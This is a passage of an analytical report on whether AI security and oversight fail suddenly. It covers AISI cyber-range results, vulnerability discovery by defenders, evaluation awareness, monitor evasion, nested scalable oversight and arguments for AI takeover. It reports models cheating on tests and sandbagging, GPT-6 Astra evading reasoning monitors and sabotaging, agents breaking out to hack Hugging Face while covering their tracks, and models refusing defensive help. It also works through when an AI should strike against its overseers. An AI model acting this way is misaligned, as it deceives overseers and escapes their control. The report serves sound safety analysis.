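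Longer-term measures show that AI cyber capability is growing fast and that the growth has sped up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI could not measure these two models well because they completed nearly all of its longest tasks, only six of which took a human eight hours or more.

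Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. There was a real jump in this skill, equal to several months of the steady progress already under way.

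#### From none to all

The results on Zero Energy come closer to a sudden failure. AISI spent five months building this range, which has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a true success rate below 76% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 11, so GPT-6 Astra's rate is probably higher than that.

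OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, so the defence went from holding every time to failing every time between two models released eight weeks apart. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

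But the result doesn't show that the contest at each barrier is steep, because an attacker whose effort grows quickly would produce the same pattern. With a single entry point, a steepness of r = 10 and an attacker whose effort doubles every year, the fall from 90% to 10% takes 7.6 months. If the effort doubles every 4.7 months instead, the fall takes 3 months. Models also arrive in discrete releases, so nobody saw how a model halfway between Sol and Astra would have done. The range also had no planted route, so there was no fixed list of steps for measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's partial progress.

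Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways the setup made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. Some Windows defences were off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The configuration error also put the models further inside the network than AISI had planned.

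The lack of a security team hides a difference between the two successful models. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Suppose a security team had a constant chance per hour of noticing an intrusion and took 10 hours on average to notice one. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would go unnoticed 1.4% of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours 21% of the time. Both models score 100% on the range, but the newer one would escape this team's notice 15 times as often. A test with active defenders would probably show a more gradual improvement than Zero Energy did, because success would depend on the attacker's speed and stealth as well as its ability to get through.

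Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. However, AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, and undetected cheating could make a model look more skilled than it is.

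The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised on the range. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, which would be enough for criminals who don't care which company they attack.

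### What defenders gain from the same models

Defenders also have access to these models, sometimes before attackers do. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

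It is unclear how much of this increase came from a better model, because Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, which led companies to search much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Both improvements would help teams with limited time for repairs.

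AISI also used several advanced models in a two-week exercise to search a staging copy of its research platform for flaws. The models helped staff find and fix several real problems, including a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that this advantage for defenders might shrink.

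Whether defenders gain an advantage depends on the flaws they miss. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the defender repairs 90 of them before attackers begin to look. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding and exploiting each flaw, independently of the others and of which ones the defender found, they have a 65% chance of exploiting at least one that is still open. Now suppose better models raise the attackers' chance per flaw to 50%. If the defender repairs 95 flaws, the attackers' overall chance rises from 65% to 97%. If the defender repairs 99, it falls from 65% to 50%.

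The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic when the attacker and defender use the same model. The model would often have found the same flaws for the defender as it finds for the attacker, so a defender that searches first and repairs every flaw it finds leaves mostly flaws that the model tends to miss. This shared weakness helps the defender. The curl result is consistent with this, since earlier tools had left little for Mythos Preview to find.

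The advantage lasts only while defenders have the better model or the earlier start. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the leading ones by four to six months, and he expects some of them to have hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. No developer will be able to withdraw the downloaded copies or monitor how people use them. He advises organisations to install security fixes within hours instead of days, but most administrators of PHP servers took far longer than that in October.

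## Evidence from the oversight of AI systems

When an overseer misses a mistake by an AI system, there may be no sign that anything went wrong, whereas a hacked server usually leaves evidence. Researchers therefore learn about oversight mostly from games in which one model tries to fool another, from planted tests, and from what developers report about their own models.

A developer oversees an advanced model in roughly four stages:

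- Training signal: people or other models score its outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.
- Evaluation: testers probe the model before release.
- Monitoring: other models watch what it does in use, and can flag or block an action.
- Human review: people check its work and the flagged cases, and decide what to do.

These stages often work as layers rather than as links in a chain. If training has taught a coding agent to hide failed tests, evaluators can still discover the habit, a monitor can flag an instance of it, and a reviewer can reject the code. One failure is enough to cause serious harm only if no later stage can act in time, or if the later stages rely on the one that failed.

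### Training finds the overseer's weak point

People can't score millions of outputs, so developers train helper models to do most of the scoring. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from a research non-profit, argues that training tends to exploit these helpers. Training favours whatever raises the score, so if the helper overrates some kind of wrong answer and the model happens to produce one, that kind of answer becomes more common. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and the essay notes that the adversary may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process".

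The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose a helper gives full marks to every correct answer, and also to wrong answers that make up 0.1% of the model's output. If half the answers are correct, only 0.2% of the full marks go to wrong answers. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, 91% of the full marks go to wrong answers, and training mostly teaches the model to exploit the helper.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

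Training draws on so many scores that a single wrong one does little harm, but a consistent flaw in the scoring can shape the model's behaviour. People can correct the helper during training, but FAR.AI warned that the model might exploit new flaws faster than people could fix them.

The essay rated this risk as high for methods where the helper's scores directly train the model, such as human feedback and debate. It rated the risk as low to medium for tools that only test the model, though even these face some selection pressure if developers use the results to decide which training runs to continue. The ratings were subjective, and their best support was evidence that very capable systems can still be easy to exploit. FAR.AI's researchers had trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97%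 of their games. The researchers therefore preferred alignment methods that could tolerate a faulty helper.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can catch flaws left by training only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, undermines this condition.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed open awareness about 13% of the time that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent test-like situations, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results.

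Models have since become more aware of being evaluated, though the measurements differ too much to form a single trend. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises the company for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

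In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so the result is tentative and the size of the effect may not carry over to other environments.

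If those rates did apply generally, and Fable 5.2 recognised 43% of its tests, testers would measure a cheating rate of 22% when the true rate was 34%. If it recognised every test, they would measure 7%. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in these measurements but not the bias.

A model that knows it is being tested can score higher or lower than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses the possibility that a misaligned model could sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce the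 monitoring it faces.

Evaluation awareness is therefore a weakness of all tests that rely on observing the model's behavior. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings. These methods can fail for other reasons, so they add real layers of oversight.

According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic judged that the safety argument for Mythos 5.2 still had more than enough support, although new capabilities had weakened three of its eight main claims. Mowshowitz broadly agrees for now. But each release comes with an argument about what has changed since the last one, so a developer could plausibly dismiss every small change until the whole layered argument no longer holds, without anybody noticing.

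### Monitoring reasoning and actions

Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could sandbag, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

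These tests show what the models can do under pressure, which may be very different from what they do unprompted. Monitors can watch actions as well as reasoning. Forkast reports that monitoring Astra's actions alone worked better than it had with Sol. Mowshowitz thinks that monitors with access to both actions and reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Reading the reasoning is becoming a weaker defence, but a developer that also monitors actions has a second layer that may still be effective.

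Whether one missed action is enough to defeat oversight depends on whether anyone can undo it. In the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. OpenAI could still respond. It paused some model development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor the models, and began work on automated shutdown. If an agent had copied its own weights to a server outside the company's control, a later shutdown would not have recovered them.

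### Which side gains more from capability

Both overseers and the models they oversee improve, so the balance depends on which side gains more. Engels and colleagues measured this with 14 language models, from small open ones to a 2025 version of GPT-4o. They compared each model's chess-style ratings as overseer and attacker with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers.

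They expected general ability to matter only within a range. A toddler is too weak at chess for a little extra intelligence to help, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between those extremes, they assumed that skill at the game rises in a straight line. Its slope is the number of game points that a model gains for each extra point of general ability. A simple counting game produced roughly this pattern, and they went on to four games that resemble oversight:

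- Mafia: five villagers, the overseers, try to identify one secret Mafia member, who eliminates a player each night. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster.
- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge decides without seeing the source material. On most sets of questions, judges improved and debaters, who count as the attackers, stayed the same.
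- Backdoor Code: the attacker hides a flaw in a program, which must still pass its original tests, and the overseer inspects the code. Attackers gained more from general ability, but overseers started from a higher level.
- Wargames: one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates. Monitors improved, while attackers hardly changed.

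The attackers' gains in Backdoor Code are less worrying than they look. More capable attackers produced more working backdoors, but these were no more likely to fool the overseer than working backdoors from weaker attackers, so the gain should level off once nearly every backdoor works. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones, which can spread across several files.

These slopes affect how suddenly oversight fails as attackers become more capable. In any of the four games, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 90% to 10% as the attacker gains 763 rating points. If the overseer's rating stays fixed and the attacker gains two rating points for each point of general ability, this drop takes 382 points of general ability. If the attacker's slope is near zero, as in Debate and Wargames, gains in its general ability barely change the overseer's chance of winning.

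Better debaters may have stayed level because they argue against each other, so their improvements cancel out. That would not protect the judge if both debaters cooperated in the deception. The Wargames result depends on what a narrator model judges to be plausible, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

### Nested oversight

If a model can oversee one slightly stronger than itself, the stronger model might then oversee an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It follows the weakest-link rule because every step has to succeed: a model that evades oversight at one step would become the overseer at the next. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success.

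Extra steps add more chances to fail but narrow the gap at each one. Suppose both sides gain one game point for each point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and s the overseer's advantage in the game over an equally able attacker. With n equal steps, oversight succeeds with probability

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D/n − s)/400))^(−n)

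The table shows the result for a gap of 1,000 points.

| Steps | No advantage (s = 0) | s = 400 | s = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | 3.1% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 13% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 25% | 86% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 19% | 84% |

Nesting can extend an advantage that overseers already have, but it can't create one. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best when the overseer has no advantage. They also proved that as the overseer's advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about six here.

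Using several steps of oversight also makes failure more gradual, even though every step must succeed. With an advantage of 400 points, the success rate of one-step oversight falls from 90% to 10% as the gap grows by 763 points. With the best number of steps for each gap, the same fall takes about 1,660 points. Once the gap is large, each additional 200 points adds another step, which succeeds 76% of the time.

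Engels and colleagues applied the same method to the slopes they had measured, choosing the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Side that gained more | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% | Rises |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Attacker | 10.0% | Two over a middle range, then one |
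| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% | Rises |

The rates generally fall further as the gap widens. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks. The other three rates would be unacceptable for any system that could do serious harm.

However, they are weak predictions about today's models. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so predictions for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The models were also far less capable than those of late 2026. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single steps, told models to deceive instead of training them to, and relied on Chatbot Arena ratings, which measure ability imperfectly. Real steps may also depend on one another. If they tend to fail together, the process is more reliable than the product of the steps' success rates, just as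 a common weakness can help a defender with several entry points.

### Keeping control for a long time

A developer has to oversee one new system after another. Engels and colleagues suppose that each round of oversight has the same probability p of failing, that rounds occur at intervals of τ, and that any failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still having control at time t is then

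P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

and the half-life, the time at which this chance reaches 50%, is

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a risk of 1% per round, the half-life is 69 rounds, or a little under six years if there is one round a month. At a 10% risk it is 6.6 rounds, and at 0.1% it is 693. Holding rounds half as often doubles the half-life in years, so policy could reduce the danger by making risky rounds less frequent, as Engels and colleagues point out.

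At a constant risk of 1% a month, the chance of keeping control takes 219 months to fall from 90% to 10%. But the risk is unlikely to stay constant while models improve rapidly. If it starts at 1% a month and doubles every year, the chance of keeping control falls to 50% after about 28 months, and the fall from 90% to 10% takes about 38 months. The formula also doesn't allow for recovery, although developers recovered from the incidents of July 2026.

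### When AI systems do the research and the reviewing

Developers already use AI agents for some of their safety research. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps show that the next is safe. The plan produces an overall estimate of the chance that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the research.

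Part of the problem is that the errors that survive review tend to be the ones reviewers rarely catch. Suppose a draft contains 90 errors that reviewers catch 95% of the time and 10 that they catch 10% of the time. After one review, about 13.5 errors remain, and nine of them are from the group that reviewers rarely catch. A second reviewer with the same catch rates reduces the total only to about 8.3. Training on human approval has a similar effect before any reviewer sees the work, because it removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others.

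Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test to the model taking it. Reviewers may not think to look for such an error, even though it is easy to fix. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to check, and some of their arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

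Errors can arise even when each piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe but share an assumption about how agents behave. Suppose the odds that the agent is safe start out even, and each paper alone doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the agent is unsafe is 0.1%. If all ten together add no more evidence than one paper would, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance that the agent is unsafe is 33%. Papers from agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions that nobody has written down.

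Human researchers share biases too, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much worse agents are. Their argument depends more on the lack of safe feedback. In most sciences, a wrong conclusion eventually leads to a failed experiment, but a wrong conclusion about a dangerous model could lead to its release. This argument is most persuasive for failures that nobody could survive. Smaller failures give some feedback. For example, after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

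Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does, may help. But some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory way to combine them when their errors are correlated.

### Attacks on human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, point out that this gives attackers something new to attack. They use an earlier list of four requirements for effective oversight:

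- Epistemic access: overseers understand what the system is doing and what their own interventions will do.
- Causal power: they can actually change or stop it.
- Self-control: they act freely and are alert enough to do the job.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do it properly.

All four conditions must hold for an overseer to be effective, so the weakest-link rule applies to each overseer. If each condition independently holds 95% of the time, an overseer is effective 81% of the time.

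Ditz and colleagues list 11 kinds of attack on the AI system, its connection to the overseers, or the overseers themselves. Eight of them can undermine epistemic access, for example by changing what people see or the explanations they receive. A false explanation can be worse than none, because it gives overseers unjustified confidence. Other attacks cut the connection, wear people out with trivial requests, or use bribery and threats. A malicious insider alone can undermine three of the requirements. The list draws on experience with ordinary computer systems and does not cover how often such attacks happen.

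A second reviewer adds protection if one person's objection is enough to stop an action, but adds little if both reviewers read the same falsified screen. If a system waits for approval before doing anything risky, an attacker who cuts its connection to the reviewers only delays it. If it continues until somebody objects, the attacker can cut the connection to block objections.

### Where one miss is enough

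The same stage of oversight can be a layer in one use and an entry point in another.

| Stage | What can still prevent harm after a miss | When one miss is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Evaluation can reveal a bad habit | The later stages share the flaw that caused it |
| Evaluation | Monitors and reviewers see the model in use | The developer publishes the weights and can't withdraw them |
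| Monitoring | A reviewer can stop or reverse the action | The action is irreversible and the monitor was the last check |
| Human review | The developer can reverse the decision | The reviewer approves an irreversible action or an untrustworthy overseer |

Day-to-day oversight of a model that developers can still withdraw is mostly layered. Nested oversight follows the weakest-link rule, as does any irreversible action with only one check before it. The number of independent layers a developer has depends on how many weaknesses the stages share, and evaluation awareness suggests that they share many.

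An error missed in the layered part can also affect the nested part. The GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes a model that alters test results or gives researchers a misleading account of an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but if it got past both automated checks and human review, it could compromise the safety measures for future models. Later researchers might find the error. If each new generation had an independent 50% chance of doing so, the error would survive three generations 12.5% of the time. In the meantime, the developer could have released models whose safety depended on the flawed research.

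## The argument for sudden failure, premise by premise

A flawed piece of safety research that misled several generations of developers would be a slow way to lose control of AI. The argument for sudden failure describes a fast one. An attacker improves steadily until it gets past the defence at one point, and the defender loses everything with no chance to try again. The argument needs five premises:

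1. Some single breach is enough for a catastrophe.
2. The attacker can find the weakest point and concentrate on it.
3. The attacker's capability overtakes the defence at that point.
4. Nobody catches the breach in time.
5. Nobody can undo the harm.

People often draw several conclusions from these premises at once, but each conclusion needs different premises. One breach decides the outcome if a single breach is enough and nobody catches it in time. If the attacker can also find the weakest point, the outcome depends on the worst defence rather than the typical one. If nobody can undo the harm, the defenders don't get a second try.

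The conclusion that failure will be sudden has the least support. If luck strongly affects the contest, the transition is wide, and all five premises can be true while the risk grows over a decade. The loss would still come on a particular day, just as a house with a 1% chance of burning down each year would burn down in one night. A failure caused by not catching a breach in time is sudden only in the sense that it is too fast to correct.

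The argument needs all five premises, and multiplying their individual probabilities understates the chance that all five hold. The premises tend to be true together, because a very capable attacker makes most of them more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems become so capable that each premise is 95% likely, and an 80% chance that they stay weaker and each premise is 30% likely. Each premise then has an overall probability of 43%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1.5%, but the probability that all five hold is about 16% if they are independent within each case.

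### One breach

Writers on AI takeover often start from the many-to-one problem, in which a defender has to secure many vulnerabilities and an attacker needs only one. Hacking, manipulating people and designing new weapons are different routes to power. If an AI system could take control through hacking alone, good defences against manipulation wouldn't prevent it. The argument is sound but close to true by definition, because it applies only to a route that is sufficient for takeover and doesn't establish that any such route exists.

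Even a short takeover would probably require several steps. The AI system might have to leave its training environment, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon, and then make a credible threat. Each step gives the defender a chance to stop it. If the system has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 steps unnoticed, it has a 36% chance of completing them all unnoticed.

The reply to this objection is that early steps can make later ones easier. If the third step disables the monitoring, the other 17 carry no risk of detection, and the system's chance of avoiding detection rises from 36% to 86%. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the July attack on Hugging Face, so a defender shouldn't assume the steps are independent.

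In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the problem to a war. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. From 1929, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along most of its borders, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its generals expected a German army to take at least three days to cross the forest, and more probably a week, which would have given France time to bring up troops. In May 1940, the Germans got through faster than expected, and France fell.

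Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a project allows second tries because some of its parts do. France, for example, could have lost many skirmishes and still won the war, but it had only one try at the war as a whole. By the same reasoning, a hundred harmless breaches at AI companies don't show that the next one will be harmless.

This supports the claim about second tries better than the claim about single breaches, since a project with only one try can also fail through many small errors. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't require failure to be sudden. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, and France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

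The best-known opposing view comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use the weakest-link argument against policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A leak of model weights could defeat such a policy, and if many products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all. They would put the main defences downstream, where an attacker tries to use what the AI has provided.

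For example, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker with instructions for making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply practical know-how. Better screening of synthetic biology orders therefore adds a layer of defence that still works after a jailbreak. So whether one breach is enough to cause harm depends partly on policy and can differ from one kind of harm to another.

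### Finding the weak point

An attacker that can't safely test a defence has to guess where the defence is weakest, and it may not get another try if it guesses wrong. This matters most for an AI system acting against its overseers, because a developer that catches the system can retrain it or shut it down.

Suppose the system would succeed with probability s if it acted now, and with probability s′ if it acted later. It has probability q of still being in a position to act later. If a failed attempt gains it nothing, acting now is better only when

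s > q × s′

If the system has a 50% chance of succeeding later and a 60% chance (q) of still being in use then, it does better to wait unless its chance of succeeding now is above 30%. If it expects its developer to replace it soon, so that q is 10%, that threshold falls to 5%. Impatient systems would therefore mostly fail, and their failures would warn the defender, but a patient system would give no such warning.

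Yudkowsky expects safe tests to reveal little for a similar reason. If a system is too weak to win and reasons correctly, it will conclude that it can't win yet, so its good behavior in the test doesn't show what it would do once it could. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, even if they don't get any smarter in between.

The nearest real case is less strategic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that used unauthorised channels to communicate and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. They were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI didn't know about one of the flaws until the models found it, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent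 of OpenAI's loss of control* said nobody could patch everything "a creative AI can do". The incident is good evidence that AI agents can find weak points without help, but much weaker evidence that they can identify the weakest one or would hold back until success was likely.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks uncertainty would hardly hold back a sufficiently advanced attacker. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* borrows a joke by James Mickens, in which a good password will protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Ordinary computer security assumes that no enemy will use a state's resources to attack you in particular. Organisations that do face such enemies also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent worry for AI is whether it is aligned.

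The comparison explains why ordinary precautions might fail, but it assumes an attacker of extraordinary ability. Intelligence services sometimes fail and get caught, so even a very strong attacker may have to account for uncertainty.

### A defence that also improves

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, so an attacker that improves quickly may gain on the defence only slowly. Suppose the attacker's effective effort doubles every five months and the steepness of the contest is r = 10. If the defender's effort stays constant, the defence's chance of holding falls from 90% to 10% in about three months. If the defender's effort doubles every six months, the ratio of their efforts doubles only every 30 months, and the same fall takes about 19 months. Defensive AI can therefore make failure more gradual as well as delay it.

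Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems and fix flaws before anyone attacks. Google, for instance, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. In their 2026 essay, they note that automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years. Everyone had access to these tools, but defenders could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) adds that AI agents could give even small businesses and charities a round-the-clock security team to install patches and watch for suspicious activity.

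However, an average improvement in defence doesn't help much if attackers can choose the places that haven't improved. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. They also concede that the balance was briefly "completely upset" in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect that AI might upset it again.

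Defenders may also have trouble getting access to the best models. BTPM reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models refused when Hugging Face asked them for help responding to the July attack. The models' safeguards did not distinguish analysing an exploit from using one. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. So a safeguard that keeps a model from helping attackers can also weaken the defence elsewhere.

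Oversight is also difficult because a monitoring model similar to the one it checks may share its blind spots, or even cooperate with it. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and other controls will be valuable while AI is close to human ability, but considers them a way to gain time and expects them to stop working as AI becomes much more capable.

Neither camp bases its case on a discontinuous jump. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* summarises an earlier essay of theirs as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The AI Futures Project expects progress to be continuous but extremely fast once AI systems take over AI research. If the attacker's effort doubled every month while the defender's stayed the same, the three-month fall in the example would take 19 days, so failure could be sudden in calendar time without any discontinuity.

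### Noticing in time

The July attack is the best-documented test so far of whether anyone would catch an AI system in time. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that by 26 May, OpenAI's models had reached the open internet from a test environment, and that an internal team noticed. The breach of Hugging Face began more than six weeks later, on 11 July, and the agents did much of the work within 13 hours.

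*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had several warning signs and didn't act on them. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In July, at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion with its own AI models.

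The time a defender has to respond therefore depends on which sign it acts on. A security team that needed a week to respond could have prevented the breach by acting on the signs in May, but if it had waited for the attack itself, which was fast, it would have been far too late.

Anthropic took even longer to notice its breaches, which began in April. It found them in late July, when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report that these tests included 141,006 evaluations. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told them that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is.

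These delays support the premise, but they don't show that anybody would miss a catastrophe in progress. The breaches did limited damage, and more damaging breaches are usually easier to notice. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. It would be the last if later systems hid their actions better, or if developers learned nothing from this one.

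Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual adoption to give people time to find and fix faults. An organisation won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its operators would shut it down and redesign it. Financial controls and safety regulations would add further checks.

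A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because AI also helps people detect it and developers can examine a model's internals. The AI Futures Project objects that they focus on the most cautious adopters, although the boldest set the pace. It cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. AI companies can use a new model internally before the public hears of it.

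Gradual adoption also offers little protection from misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

### The second try

Some harm is permanent because it also destroys the means of repair. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could travel there to fix faults, so its engineers built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could then no longer receive a correction, and contact was permanently lost.

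An emergency shutdown system for AI could fail in the same way if the AI could interfere with it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects such interference from any superintelligent system activated before researchers have solved alignment. On this view, people could never regain control of the system or change its goals.

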